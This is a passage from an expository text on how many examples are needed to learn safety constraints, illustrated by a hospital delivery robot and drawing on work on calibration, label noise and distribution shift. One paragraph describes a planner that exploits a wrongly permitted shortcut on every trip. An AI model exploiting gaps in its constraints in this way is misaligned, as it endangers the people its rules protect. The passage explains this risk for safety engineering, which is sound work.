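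The hospital needs 299 unsafe cases to be 95% confident that its own threshold permits at most 1% of such cases. The binomial sum with d = 1 applies because the threshold is a one-sided limit that a single example determines. With 1,000 unsafe cases, conformal calibration uses the tenth-lowest score, while the high-confidence version uses the fifth-lowest and refuses somewhat more. A company with thousands of separately calibrated robots might accept a guarantee that holds on average across them, but a hospital that will calibrate once and use the result for years should ask for the stronger guarantee.

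Neither guarantee depends on the quality of the score. Random scores would also meet the 1% limit, but only by refusing about 99% of safe cases. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) adds that a badly calibrated score can push the threshold to an extreme value, where the actual rate varies more from sample to sample. A very coarse score, such as one that is always 0, 0.5 or 1, leaves few places to put a threshold, and *ConformalGuard* (2026) found that calibration then had practically no effect at low error rates.

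The hospital can apply the same method to safe cases to limit false refusals. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) does this to limit how often a language model's safety filter interferes with text that was already safe. *ConformalGuard* calibrated an email filter where 2% of messages were phishing, and reduced legitimate emails flagged from 83 to 58 per 10,000.

### Disasters too rare to sample

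*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that machine learning can't make a system safe against rare disasters. If a kind of disaster occurs with probability p, Yao says, a learner needs more than 1/p independent real-world samples, because a smaller sample will probably contain no such disaster. For a sufficiently rare disaster, nobody can collect that many, which Yao calls a statistical impossibility.

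The arithmetic is right for a learner that waits for disasters. If each sample has probability p of showing a disaster, 1/p samples give only a 63% chance of seeing one, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p. The number of cases needed for a zero-failure test also grows in proportion to 1/p. Yao thinks powerful systems will need an error rate of at most one in a billion. Demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion cases without a failure, or 41,000 years of the robot's trips.

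The required failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per decision or per hour. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second and failing once in a billion decisions would fail every 11.6 days. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the aviation industry's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and argues that such limits are public choices about acceptable risk. Applied to each hour that Yao's system runs, the aviation limit would be 3.6 million times stricter than the per-decision rate.

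A learner doesn't always have to see a disaster to prevent it. The 1/p count applies when the learner must choose between constraint sets that differ only in how they treat the disaster. If the true safe set is a box, 1,312 safe cases are enough to learn a box that forbids the robot to move at 3 metres per second, even if a fault would cause that speed only once in ten million trips. The closure, which is the smallest box containing the safe examples, excludes that speed because it lies outside their range.

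This relies on the hospital being right about the box. If the assumption fails in one case in a million, random testing will take about 3 million cases to reveal it. Prior knowledge removes the need to see the disaster, but somebody has to justify that knowledge by other means, such as physics or the design of the brakes.

Knowing how often a hazard occurs also reduces the number of test cases needed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how testers can weight results from each class of situation by how often that class occurs in use. Suppose wet ramps make up one case in 10,000. If the robot handles 299 staged wet-ramp cases correctly, the hospital has 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of them. Wet-ramp failures then make up less than one in a million of all cases. Supporting that limit with random cases would have taken 3 million of them.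 For this estimate to hold, the hospital must know how often wet ramps occur, and the staged cases must resemble real ones. The hospital also needs a separate argument for every other hazard.

Kaur makes a similar point about tests in which experts search for a failure. Suppose a search would find one in 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful search then makes the system's odds of being dangerous nine times lower. If a dangerous system fails on one random prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on one in 2,000, testers would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get as much evidence. Testers can estimate the 90% by running the search on a system with a known flaw. The hospital could secretly switch off a rule and see whether its testers notice, although finding one planted flaw doesn't show that they would find a different one.

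These methods work only for hazards somebody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses the rest by trying to limit the probability that the next case reveals a new type of failure. Testers record each new type as it appears, so they don't need a complete list at the start. But without further assumptions, showing that this probability is below one in a million still takes about 3 million random cases.

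Yao's argument is therefore strongest for harms that are rare and hard to describe in advance. Yao also argues that engineers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, which makes it harder to justify any assumption about the form of the safe set. But engineers can state many of a delivery robot's physical limits and build them in, and Yao's list of ways forward includes systems that are safe by construction.

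## When rules are vague and labellers disagree

Most of the counts so far assume that the labels are correct and that the hypothesis class contains the true safe set. Real labels often conflict, and the remedy depends on the cause. A nurse may misread a case that a sharp rule covers, for instance by overlooking a speed of 1.3 metres per second. Two careful nurses may differ over whether a lift is "occupied" when its only passenger is asleep on a trolley. Or the nurses may all agree, but the committee forgot a rule, so no constraint set in the class matches their labels.

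The hospital can usually tell these situations apart by collecting some labels twice.

| Cause | Same nurse, same case, a month later | Two nurses, same case | What more examples achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless labels | Sometimes differs | Sometimes differ | The learned set approaches the true one |
| Borderline cases | Mostly the same | Often differ | A better estimate of how opinion divides |
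| True rule outside the class | The same | Agree | The learned set approaches the best in the class, which is still wrong |

### What a wrong "safe" label does

Safe-only learning is the most fragile method, because rule elimination removes a rule as soon as one example labelled safe breaks it. If one in 1,000 examples labelled safe is really unsafe, about 14 of the 14,163 examples are wrong, and each breaks at least one true rule. If 100 of the committee's rules are true and each wrong example breaks one of them at random, the learner loses about 13. Further examples can only remove more rules. The box is just as fragile, since one trip at 3 metres per second wrongly labelled safe raises the learned speed limit to 3.

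The learner can fix this by striking out a rule only after several examples have broken it. False rules then take longer to remove, so the learner needs more data. If it waits for the fifth violation, it needs about 50,900 examples to bring the average share of false refusals down to 1%, compared with 7,360 when one violation is enough. That is more than eight months of trips instead of five weeks. About 51 labels are wrong by then, but if each is equally likely to count against any of 100 true rules, the chance that any true rule reaches five violations is 2%.

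Mistakes are often not spread evenly. If the nurses keep approving the same kind of unsafe trip, all 51 wrong labels may break one true rule, and the learner will discard it. To guard against every such pattern, the learner would have to keep any rule that fewer than 0.1% of the examples break. But 199 false rules just below that threshold could together refuse nearly 20% of safe cases, and more data would not help, because the wrong labels increase in proportion. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) cites a similar general result by Kearns and Li, that learning fails for a very wide range of classes if an adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the tolerance ε. The limit is stricter still for a learner that sees only one kind of label.

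Cautious learning can degrade more gradually when the learner is told the answer after each decision. *On-Line Learning with Malicious Noise and the Closure Algorithm* (Auer and Cesa-Bianchi, 1994) extends the closure method to handle wrong answers. If the method makes at most M mistakes when every answer is correct, K wrong answers raise that limit to M + (d + 1)K, where d measures the complexity of the class. When d is 200, each wrong answer could add up to 201 mistakes.

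Cases labelled unsafe make a better test possible. For each rule, Angluin and Laird's method calculates what share of the cases that break it are labelled safe. Suppose the nurses mislabel 10% of cases at random, and 400 cases break a rule. If the rule is true, all 400 are unsafe, and about 40 will be mislabelled safe. If the rule is false and half of the 400 are actually safe, about 200 will be labelled safe. Because the method compares proportions, it still works as the number of wrong labels grows with the number of cases.

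### Settling for the best available set

When no constraint set fits every label, the learner can choose the one with the fewest mistakes. To see how many examples this takes, start with a single set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its observed error on m examples differs from its true error by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Summing over all |H| sets and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

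m ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2|H|/δ).

If every set's observed error is within ε/2 of its true error, the set with the lowest observed error has a true error at most ε above the lowest true error of any set. For the 200 rules, the logarithm is 142.3 and 2/ε² is 20,000, so the hospital needs about 2.85 million examples. That is about 200 times the realizable count of 14,163 and would take the robot 39 years.

The tolerance is squared because even the best constraint set now makes some mistakes, so the learner can't reject a set for one wrong verdict, as it could in the realizable case. It has to compare error rates instead, and may have to tell 3% from 4%. With m examples, chance fluctuations in an observed error rate shrink only as 1/√m, so halving the tolerance takes four times as many examples.

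More examples bring the learned set closer to the best set on the list, but they cannot reduce the best set's error. To reduce that error, the hospital would have to add the missing rule or record whatever detail the labels depend on.

2.85 million examples are enough whatever the best error is, but fewer are needed when that error is small. The learner returns a bad set only if the best set makes unusually many mistakes on the examples or a bad set makes unusually few. Chernoff bounds on those two events give about 60,000 examples when the best error is 1%, and 364,000 when it is 10%.

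Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settle how this works for any class of VC dimension d. Their learner's error exceeds the best error L* by at most a constant times

√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/m) + (d + log(1/δ))/m,

and no learner can improve on that order in the worst case. If L* is no larger than the tolerance, the number of examples has the same order as in the realizable case. The 1/ε² takes over only as L* grows. Their constant is 700 million, so the formula shows how the requirement scales but gives no count that a hospital could use. The simple strategy of choosing the set with the fewest mistakes does slightly worse. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, show that it can lose a factor of √ln(1/L*), which is about 2 when L* is 1%.

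### Why random mistakes cost less

Suppose the true rules are on the list but each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. This is Angluin and Laird's model, with η below one half. The true set disagrees with a share η of the labels. A set that misjudges a share e of cases disagrees with

η + e(1 − 2η).

The true set therefore still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels, even though it contradicts one label in ten when η is 10%. With enough examples, the learner can approximate the true set as closely as required. The lowest disagreement rate it finds is also a rough estimate of η.

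Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this gap would again give a count with ε squared, but Angluin and Laird report that Laird later reduced the dependence to 1/ε. The saving comes from the fact that a wrong label counts equally against two sets wherever they give the same verdict. Only the cases on which they differ can change their order. A set that misjudges a share ε of cases does at least as well as the true one on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m, which leads to

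m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε × (1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

At η = 10%, the last factor is 0.4, so the 200 rules need 35,407 examples, two and a half times as many as with perfect labels. At η = 40%, they need about 701,000. For a class of VC dimension d, *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives the number of examples needed as order d/(εΔ²), up to logarithmic factors, where Δ is the difference between η and one half.

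Finding the set of rules with the fewest mistakes may take a computer too long. Angluin and Laird prove that the problem is NP-complete even for rule lists like the committee's. Their method avoids this search by testing each rule separately, which means checking only 200 rules instead of 2²⁰⁰ sets.

Nurses probably make more mistakes on some cases than others. Massart's bounded noise condition allows this, as long as the right label is more likely than the wrong one by at least a margin h on every case. The definition in *Localization of VC Classes* (2016) also requires the best possible rule to belong to the class. If nurses mislabel each kind of case at most 20% of the time, h is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* shows that under this condition the excess error is of order d/(mh), up to a logarithm, so the number of examples grows as 1/(εh). As h approaches zero,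 this rises towards the 1/ε² of the general case.

If the nurses get some kind of case wrong more often than right, more data can lead the learner to the wrong rule. In an example from Angluin and Laird, two kinds of case are both positive, which for the robot would mean safe. One makes up 10% of cases and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the other makes up 90% and is mislabelled 48% of the time. A rule that permits both disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but a rule that permits only the common kind disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner picks the second rule, which is wrong. In the same way, the learned constraints would omit a hazard that most nurses overlook. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the extreme version, in which an adversary chooses the corruptions. No learner can then get its error much below the share of corrupted examples.

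### Rules that hold to a degree

Treating every disagreement as a mistake makes little sense when the rule is unclear. Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give the example of the concept "chair". People agree about most objects but may differ over a stool or a bench. Kearns and Schapire therefore replace the yes-or-no concept with a function c(x) that takes values between 0 and 1. For the hospital, c(x) is the share of qualified judges who would call case x safe. The learner is given only one judge's verdict, which is "safe" with probability c(x), and never the share itself.

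Labellers' disagreement over a vague rule has a pattern worth learning, unlike random noise. The share who call a trip too fast should rise steadily with speed, just as the share who call a person tall rises with height.

The hospital could ask for a rule that predicts individual verdicts as well as possible, which would permit every case where c(x) is at least one half. Or it could ask for a model h of the shares themselves, with

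Pr[ |h(x) − c(x)| > γ ] ≤ ε.

With ε at 1% and γ at 5 percentage points, the model's probabilities may be off by more than 5 points in at most 1% of cases. Kearns and Schapire prove that predicting whichever verdict is more probable under such a model gives an error rate at most ε + 2γ, here 11 points, above the best possible. The 2γ comes only from cases where the true probability is close to one half, and there even the best rule does little better than a coin toss.

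Learning theorists use the fat-shattering dimension for functions that return shares, because VC dimension doesn't apply to them. A class of functions shatters a group of cases at margin γ if each case can be given its own threshold so that, however the group is split in two, some function in the class is at least γ above the thresholds on one part and at least γ below them on the other. The fat-shattering dimension at γ is the size of the largest group the class shatters at that margin.

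If a function never rises as speed increases, its value at a slower speed must be at least as high as at a faster one. To allow every division, the thresholds must therefore fall by at least 2γ from one speed to the next, and they must all lie between γ and 1 − γ. At most 1/(2γ) speeds fit. With γ at 10 percentage points, five speeds fit, with thresholds at 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. At 1 point, 50 fit, and the dimension grows without limit as γ shrinks to zero. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved that a class of graded rules is learnable exactly when this dimension is finite at every margin. It is finite here, so the hospital can learn a graded speed rule without assuming any formula for it, but has to decide how precisely it needs to know the shares.

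### How much labellers disagree in practice

In AI safety datasets, labellers often disagree on far more than 1% of examples, so a 1% error tolerance can be too strict. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. When two labellers conflict, any filter contradicts one of them, so its average error against the two is at least half their rate of disagreement. Here that minimum is 5% to 10%, however many labelled examples the filter learns from.

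Experts do not necessarily agree more. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies to mental health prompts. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation that is 1 for identical ratings, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. It was lowest for suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each explained a coherent approach behind their ratings. Three raters are too few to show how the profession as a whole divides, but their disagreement shows that shared training and instructions don't guarantee agreement.

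Labellers also disagree most on the prompts that are hardest for a filter to judge. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected harm ratings from 100 people on each of 150 prompts, and found that the ratings varied most at middle to high levels of harm. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled prompts that a strong safety filter had misjudged. When the labels were reduced to safe or harmful, the annotators' agreement was κ = 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two labels were equally common, two annotators would have disagreed on 22.5% of prompts. Both datasets deliberately favour borderline cases, so labellers should disagree less on ordinary traffic.

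Some of the conflict is avoidable. Oesterling and colleagues also studied DICES, in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Better instructions would correct that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the written policy did not settle. Demographic groups also differed systematically, and a clearer policy could settle those differences only by taking a side.

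### A second label or another case

A hospital with a fixed budget can label more cases once or fewer cases several times. If the rules are clear and each nurse independently mislabels 10% of cases, a majority vote of three nurses mislabels 2.8%. The 200 rules then need 35,407 cases with one label each, or 21,137 cases with three, according to the formula for random mistakes.

The second plan uses 63,411 labels, nearly twice as many as the first, but 14,270 fewer cases. It costs less only if finding a case costs more than about twice as much as labelling it once. Routine trips cost almost nothing to find, so one label each is better. Unsafe cases may take years to collect, so several nurses should check each one.

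Labelling cases twice can also show why labels vary. If 60% of single labels on similar cases are "safe", every case may be borderline, or 60% may be clearly safe and the rest clearly unsafe because of a detail nobody recorded. Two nurses labelling the same case would disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time if every case were borderline, but almost never if the cases were clear. A few hundred cases labelled twice would be enough to see the difference, so the hospital could label a random part of its sample twice and the rest once. DICES has many more labels per case, with 123 verdicts on each conversation (43,050 ratings in total). That is enough to estimate each conversation's share of "safe" verdicts to within about 9 percentage points, but the dataset covers only 350 conversations.

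### Referring cases to a person

The robot can refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the hospital wants it to act alone only where at least 90% of judges would call the case safe, and to refuse where fewer than half would. If the learned model is accurate to within 5 percentage points, the robot should act alone when the predicted share is at least 95%, refuse when it is below 45%, and refer the rest. A more accurate model would allow smaller margins, so staff would have fewer cases to review. These margins don't protect against larger errors, which the model may make on one case in a hundred.

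A second opinion corrects careless mistakes but doesn't make a borderline case clear. If 60% of nurses would permit a case, the robot's permission depends on which nurse is on duty. Referral gives consistent results only if the hospital names someone with the authority to decide and records the decisions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, used a similar procedure to label outputs. Two experts judged each output separately and flagged uncertain cases for a third.

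The committee could also write rules that leave some cases undefined. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) finds that learning a class of such rules takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same as for rules that decide every case. Referring a case because the rules are vague is different from refusing to judge an unfamiliar case, where the problem is a lack of examples rather than a lack of agreement.

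### Whether more examples can settle a vague rule

One view is that the rule itself is vague. If the meaning of "too close to a patient" doesn't distinguish 0.79 metres from 0.81, no set of labels can reveal a boundary between them. Jafari and colleagues argue similarly that neither averaging nor adding annotators can resolve the psychiatrists' disagreement, because their ratings come from incompatible ideas of good care. The average of their scores may describe a reply that none of them would endorse.

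A hospital can adopt a convention for what counts as safe, and a learner can learn it. "Safe means that at least two of these three nurses would permit it" is a definite rule, even though the word "safe" is vague. Individual labellers' standards are also regular enough to learn, at least approximately. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple models to each labeller's verdicts on BeaverTails, and these models predicted 73% to 90% of new verdicts correctly.

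Some conventions for deciding which cases are safe are much easier to apply than others. If a case counts as safe when at least 90% of all nurses would permit it, telling 90% support from 88% takes about 2,600 verdicts on that case. A named panel of three avoids the need for so many verdicts, but the rule it applies may change when a member leaves.

The data doesn't determine how to resolve disagreements between labellers. A majority vote can permit a case that one group consistently considers dangerous, and Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had objections that the majority label left out. They suggest adding each group's distinctive rules to the majority's, which can only make the filter stricter. A stricter filter suits a robot that can wait in a corridor, but a chatbot may also do harm by refusing to answer someone in a crisis.

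The reply works for building a filter, because the learner needs only a definite target. But the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. An error of 1% means the robot departs from the panel's verdict in one case in a hundred, and if the panel underestimates a danger, the robot will learn the same mistake.

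## When new cases differ from the examples

Suppose the robot's examples come from the hospital's old wing, where no floor slopes by more than 2 degrees, and the hospital opens a new wing with a 5-degree ramp. Two boxes are identical except that one permits slopes of up to 4 degrees and the other permits slopes of up to 6. They give the same result for every case in the old wing, so no number of labels from there can show which is right, but they give different results every time the robot reaches the ramp. Likewise, if the old wing has no lift, its labels can't show whether the rule about hot liquids in an occupied lift is in force.

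Adil and Błasiok (2025) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that when two distributions do not overlap, labels from one carry no information about the other, even for someone who knows exactly how often each case occurs in both.

### When familiar cases become more common

The hospital is better off if the new wing has only kinds of case that the old one had. If steep ramps made up 1% of cases in the old wing and 20% in the new one, and the mix is otherwise the same, ramp cases are 20 times as common and all others are slightly rarer.

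If no event is more than B times as likely in use as in training, then neither is a mistake by the learned constraint set, so its error can grow by at most a factor of B. (This is the smoothness assumption from the section on borrowed logs, with q = 1 and σ = 1/B.) To keep the error in the new wing within 1% when B is 20, the hospital has to learn to a tolerance of 0.05% in the old wing. Instead of 14,163 examples, the 200 rules then need about 283,000, which is almost four years of trips.

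If the hospital knows how much more common each kind of case has become, the nurse can label just the ramp cases from the old log and a random 4% of the others. This sample has the new wing's mix, with 20% of cases on ramps. It is one twentieth of the log, so the nurse would label about 14,163 of 283,000 logged cases.

### Reweighting old examples

The hospital may instead have a labelled sample from the old wing and want to estimate a finished constraint set's error rate in the new one. Importance weighting multiplies each mistake by the case's probability in the new wing divided by its probability in the old. Here a mistake on a ramp counts 20 times and any other mistake 0.81 times. Averaged over all possible samples, the weighted error rate equals the error rate in the new wing.

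The estimate from any one sample can still be far off, though. Suppose the constraint set misclassifies 5% of ramp cases and nothing else, so its error in the new wing is 1%. A sample of 1,000 old cases contains about ten ramp cases, and 61% of such samples contain no mistakes, which gives an estimate of zero. A single mistake gives an estimate of 2%.

The average squared weight in the old wing measures this loss of precision. It is 4.65 in the ramp example, so 10,000 weighted cases give about as much precision as 2,150 unweighted ones. Statisticians call 2,150 the effective sample size. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) connects effective sample size to generalization bounds, and *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the average squared weight limits the variance of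 the weighted loss.

This measure can stay finite even when B is infinite. Suppose speeds follow a bell curve, and the new wing's average speed is one standard deviation higher. The ratio then grows without limit at high speeds, but the average squared weight is only 2.7. With a shift of three standard deviations, the average squared weight is about 8,100, so 10,000 old cases are worth little more than one new case. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees for unbounded weights whose average square is finite, and describe simple cases where weighting fails.

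In practice, the hospital has to estimate the weights as well. A common method trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones and converts its probabilities into weights. Another estimates the two distributions separately and divides the new by the old. Adil and Błasiok show that this second method works if the learner ignores cases whose estimated weight exceeds a cutoff B, provided such cases are rare in the new wing. Many researchers had thought the method too inaccurate, because a small error in the denominator can make the weight very wrong. With the cutoff, estimating an error rate to within ε takes on the order of B²/ε² labelled cases. For B = 20 and ε = 1%, that is 4 million, ignoring constant factors, and the estimate of the old distribution must be accurate to 0.05%.

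Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the total number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible cases grows, although nearly all of the sample can be unlabelled new cases. This growth can occur even when the two distributions are closely related and a member of a small class is right about every new case. The factor-of-B bound avoids this problem because it also assumes that the learned set fits the old wing well.

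### A bound that adds instead of multiplying

The ratio B becomes infinite if the new wing contains anything the old one lacked, even one case in a million. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid this with a sum:

error in the new wing ≤ error in the old wing + Δ + λ.

Δ is the largest difference, over all pairs of constraint sets in the class, between how often the two sets disagree in the new wing and how often they disagree in the old wing. In the paper, it appears as half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence. λ is the lowest sum of old-wing and new-wing error that any single constraint set in the class achieves.

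The proof compares the learned set h with h*, the member that achieves λ. The error of h in the new wing is at most the error of h* there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there. That rate differs from their disagreement rate in the old wing by at most Δ. In the old wing, h and h* disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

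The table compares the two bounds for a class of constraints that set only a maximum slope, with λ equal to zero.

| Change in the new wing | B | Δ | New error after learning to 1% | New error after learning to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp cases rise from 1% to 20% | 20 | 19 points | 20% by either bound | 1% by the ratio, 19% by the sum |
| 2% of cases are on slopes steeper than any before | infinite | 2 points | 3% by the sum | 2% by the sum |

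Enough old examples can reduce the ratio bound to any level, but the sum never falls below Δ. The sum is more useful when a small share of cases is entirely new. The sum also ignores differences that no constraint set in the class can express. If the new wing has blue floors and no constraint depends on colour, the change adds nothing to Δ, although every blue-floor case is new.

The hospital can estimate Δ from unlabelled cases, but it needs tens of millions of cases from each wing to bring the published error term for the four-measurement box below one percentage point.

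λ can't be measured from unlabelled cases. It is zero if the true safe set belongs to the class, and otherwise it may be large. If the best single box for both wings misjudges 3% of old cases and 12% of new ones, λ is 15%. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that learning can fail if the two distributions differ too much or if no member of the class does well on both. This holds even under the usual "covariate shift" assumption that a case has the same chance of being safe wherever it occurs.

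They also show that reweighting can backfire. Suppose the robot's firmware offers two presets, and the old wing's trips are 90% corridors and 10% lifts. Preset 1 is right about corridors and wrong about lifts, while preset 2 is the reverse. The new wing's trips are 10% lifts and 90% ramps. An ordinary learner picks preset 1, which misjudges only 10% of the old trips. A learner that reweights the old trips ignores corridors, which the new wing lacks, and picks preset 2. If the presets also disagree about ramps and preset 2 is right, reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero. If preset 1 is right, reweighting raises the error from 10% to 90%. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell which preset is right about ramps.

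### What the closure still guarantees

If the true safe set belongs to the class, the closure permits no unsafe case. A change in the mix of cases therefore can't cause false permissions, but it can cause many false refusals. For example, a box learned in the old wing permits no slope above 2 degrees, so the robot will refuse a harmless 3-degree ramp. If every trip in the new wing crosses that ramp, the robot will refuse every trip.

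The hospital can reduce these refusals quickly by having a nurse check each one. When the nurse confirms that a refused case was safe, the learner adds it to the examples and enlarges the box. The nth safe case in the new wing can fall outside the box only if it has the highest or lowest value of some reading among the first n. At most eight of those cases can have such a value, so if the cases are independent draws, the chance that the nth is one of them is at most 8/n. Over the first 6,000 safe trips, or about a month, this gives an average of at most 60 false refusals.

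With the 200 rules, there can be at most 200 false refusals in total, since each correction removes a false rule.

This protection disappears if the class is wrong, and a new wing can expose a mistake that did no harm in the old one. If porters in the old wing sent light loads fast and heavy linen slowly, the box around those trips also permits heavy loads at high speed, which may be unsafe. In a new wing where heavy linen always travels fast, every linen trip could be a false permission. Or the new wing may have an MRI scanner, and the committee may have written no rule against the robot approaching it with a steel trolley.

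### Refusing to judge unfamiliar cases

A closure is too cautious for some classes, such as half-planes of unknown slope. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a method called Rejectron that works for any class of finite VC dimension, though it may leave some cases unjudged. It needs labelled cases from the old wing and unlabelled ones from the new. The cases in the two wings may differ in any way, but the true safe set must belong to the class and be the same in both.

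Rejectron starts with a constraint set h that fits the old labels. It then looks for another member of the class that also fits them but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new cases. If it finds one, it abstains on every case where the two disagree and repeats the search using only the remaining cases. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new sample, so the search ends within 1/ε rounds. In the opening example, the boxes with limits of 4 and 6 degrees both fit the old labels, so the robot would stop at the ramp and call a porter.

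The true safe set is always one of the candidates in this search. When the search ends, h therefore disagrees with the truth on at most ε of the new sample among the cases it still judges. Rejectron also never declines a case from the labelled old sample, so it will seldom decline other cases from the old wing. With n cases of each kind, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error on new cases is at most 2ε* and the share of old cases declined is at most ε*, where

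ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For the box, Rejectron needs about 47 million cases of each kind to keep its error within 1%. The closure needs only 1,312 safe examples to keep false refusals within 1% in the old wing, and it makes no false permissions anywhere. So the hospital would use Rejectron only for a class that lacks such a closure. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for some classes, any learner must have errors and refusals of order at least √(d/n), so the number of examples must grow as 1/ε² even with perfect labels.

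No method can put a fixed limit on how many new cases it declines, because the cases in the new wing may all be unfamiliar. But if Rejectron declines 0.5% of old cases, and no case is more than 20 times as common among the new cases as among the old, it declines at most 10% of new ones.

Rejectron detects only cases on which constraint sets in the class give different answers. If the committee forgot the scanner rule, all its constraint sets allow the steel trolley to approach, so the robot proceeds. Even if the best constraint set is wrong on only a small share η of cases in each wing, no learner can guarantee a total rate of errors and refusals below the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

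### Accepting or rejecting a whole building

In *testable learning with distribution shift*, which Klivans and colleagues introduced, the learner makes one decision about the entire new wing. It again receives labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and it must either return a constraint set or report that the distribution has changed. Any set it returns must have low error in the new wing, and it must not report a change if the two distributions are identical. It may still report a change when the differences are harmless.

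This test is simple for the closure and needs no new labels. If the true safe set belongs to the class, the closure's only mistakes are refusals, so its error can't exceed the share of new cases it refuses. The hospital can send a porter through the new wing with the robot's sensors and count how many cases the learned constraints would refuse. If they refuse none of 299 independent cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that their error in the new wing is below 1%.

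Other classes are much harder. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reports that the known method for half-spaces in d measurements assumes the old cases follow a bell-shaped distribution and takes time of order d^(1/ε²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. With four measurements and ε at 10%, the formula gives 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰ steps. Stavropoulos proves that, for a broad family of algorithms and a stricter version of the problem, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to 1/ε.

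The stricter version concerns what counts as a low error when no constraint set is perfect. The usual definition allows the learner an error of up to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any member of the class on the old cases. Suppose the two wings are identical and the best box misjudges 3% of cases. Then λ is 6% and opt is 3%, so the definition allows an error of up to 9% + ε, even though ordinary agnostic learning would achieve 3% + ε.

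Stavropoulos replaces this with a condition called shift multiaccuracy. For every constraint set f in the class, the learned rule may disagree with f on new cases at most ε more often than f disagrees with the old labels. Applying this to h*, the member that achieves λ, limits the learned rule's error in the new wing to λ + ε, which is 6% + ε in the example. When there is no shift, an efficient procedure can turn learners that meet this condition into ones that achieve 3% + ε. A learner can check the condition without new labels, but not the value of λ in the error bound.

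### Why the cases change

The hospital can prepare for a new wing because it knows when the wing will open and can collect unlabelled cases there in advance, and because the building doesn't change in response to the robot. Other changes are less predictable.

#### The robot's own actions

A robot's choices affect which cases it meets. Suppose the learned constraints wrongly permit a shortcut to one ward, and this shortcut made up 0.1% of cases during the trial. A planner that looks for the fastest permitted route may use it on every trip to that ward. Optimising for speed tends to lead to such mistakes because wrongly permitted actions are often faster than the safe alternatives. Taylor's limit on unnatural behaviour, described earlier, would let the hospital control this shift. If the robot may make no action more than eight times as likely as it was among the porters, and this also keeps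 every case within that ratio, then B is at most 8 and the 200 rules need about 113,000 examples.

Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, which researchers call *compounding error*. Suppose a robot copies porters and has a 0.01% chance of a wrong move at each step of a 300-step trip. If it could recover at once, it would make 0.03 wrong moves per trip on average. But a wrong move may take it somewhere the porters never went, where it has no example to follow. If it does everything wrong from then on, it will make about 4.5 wrong moves per trip on average.

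*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to such sequences of actions. The learner sees what experts did in the old wing, but only the situations the same experts passed through in the new one. The same action may have different effects in the new wing, for example because its polished floors lengthen braking distances. The learner finds the policies that fit the old demonstrations, picks one to follow and chooses a few others as validators. The robot follows its policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops.

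A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. If the expert's true policy and K validators were all drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that the expert's policy would disagree with the robot before any validator did would be at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. Goel and colleagues use a game-theoretic argument to show that some random way of choosing validators achieves the same bound whichever policy in the pool is the expert's.

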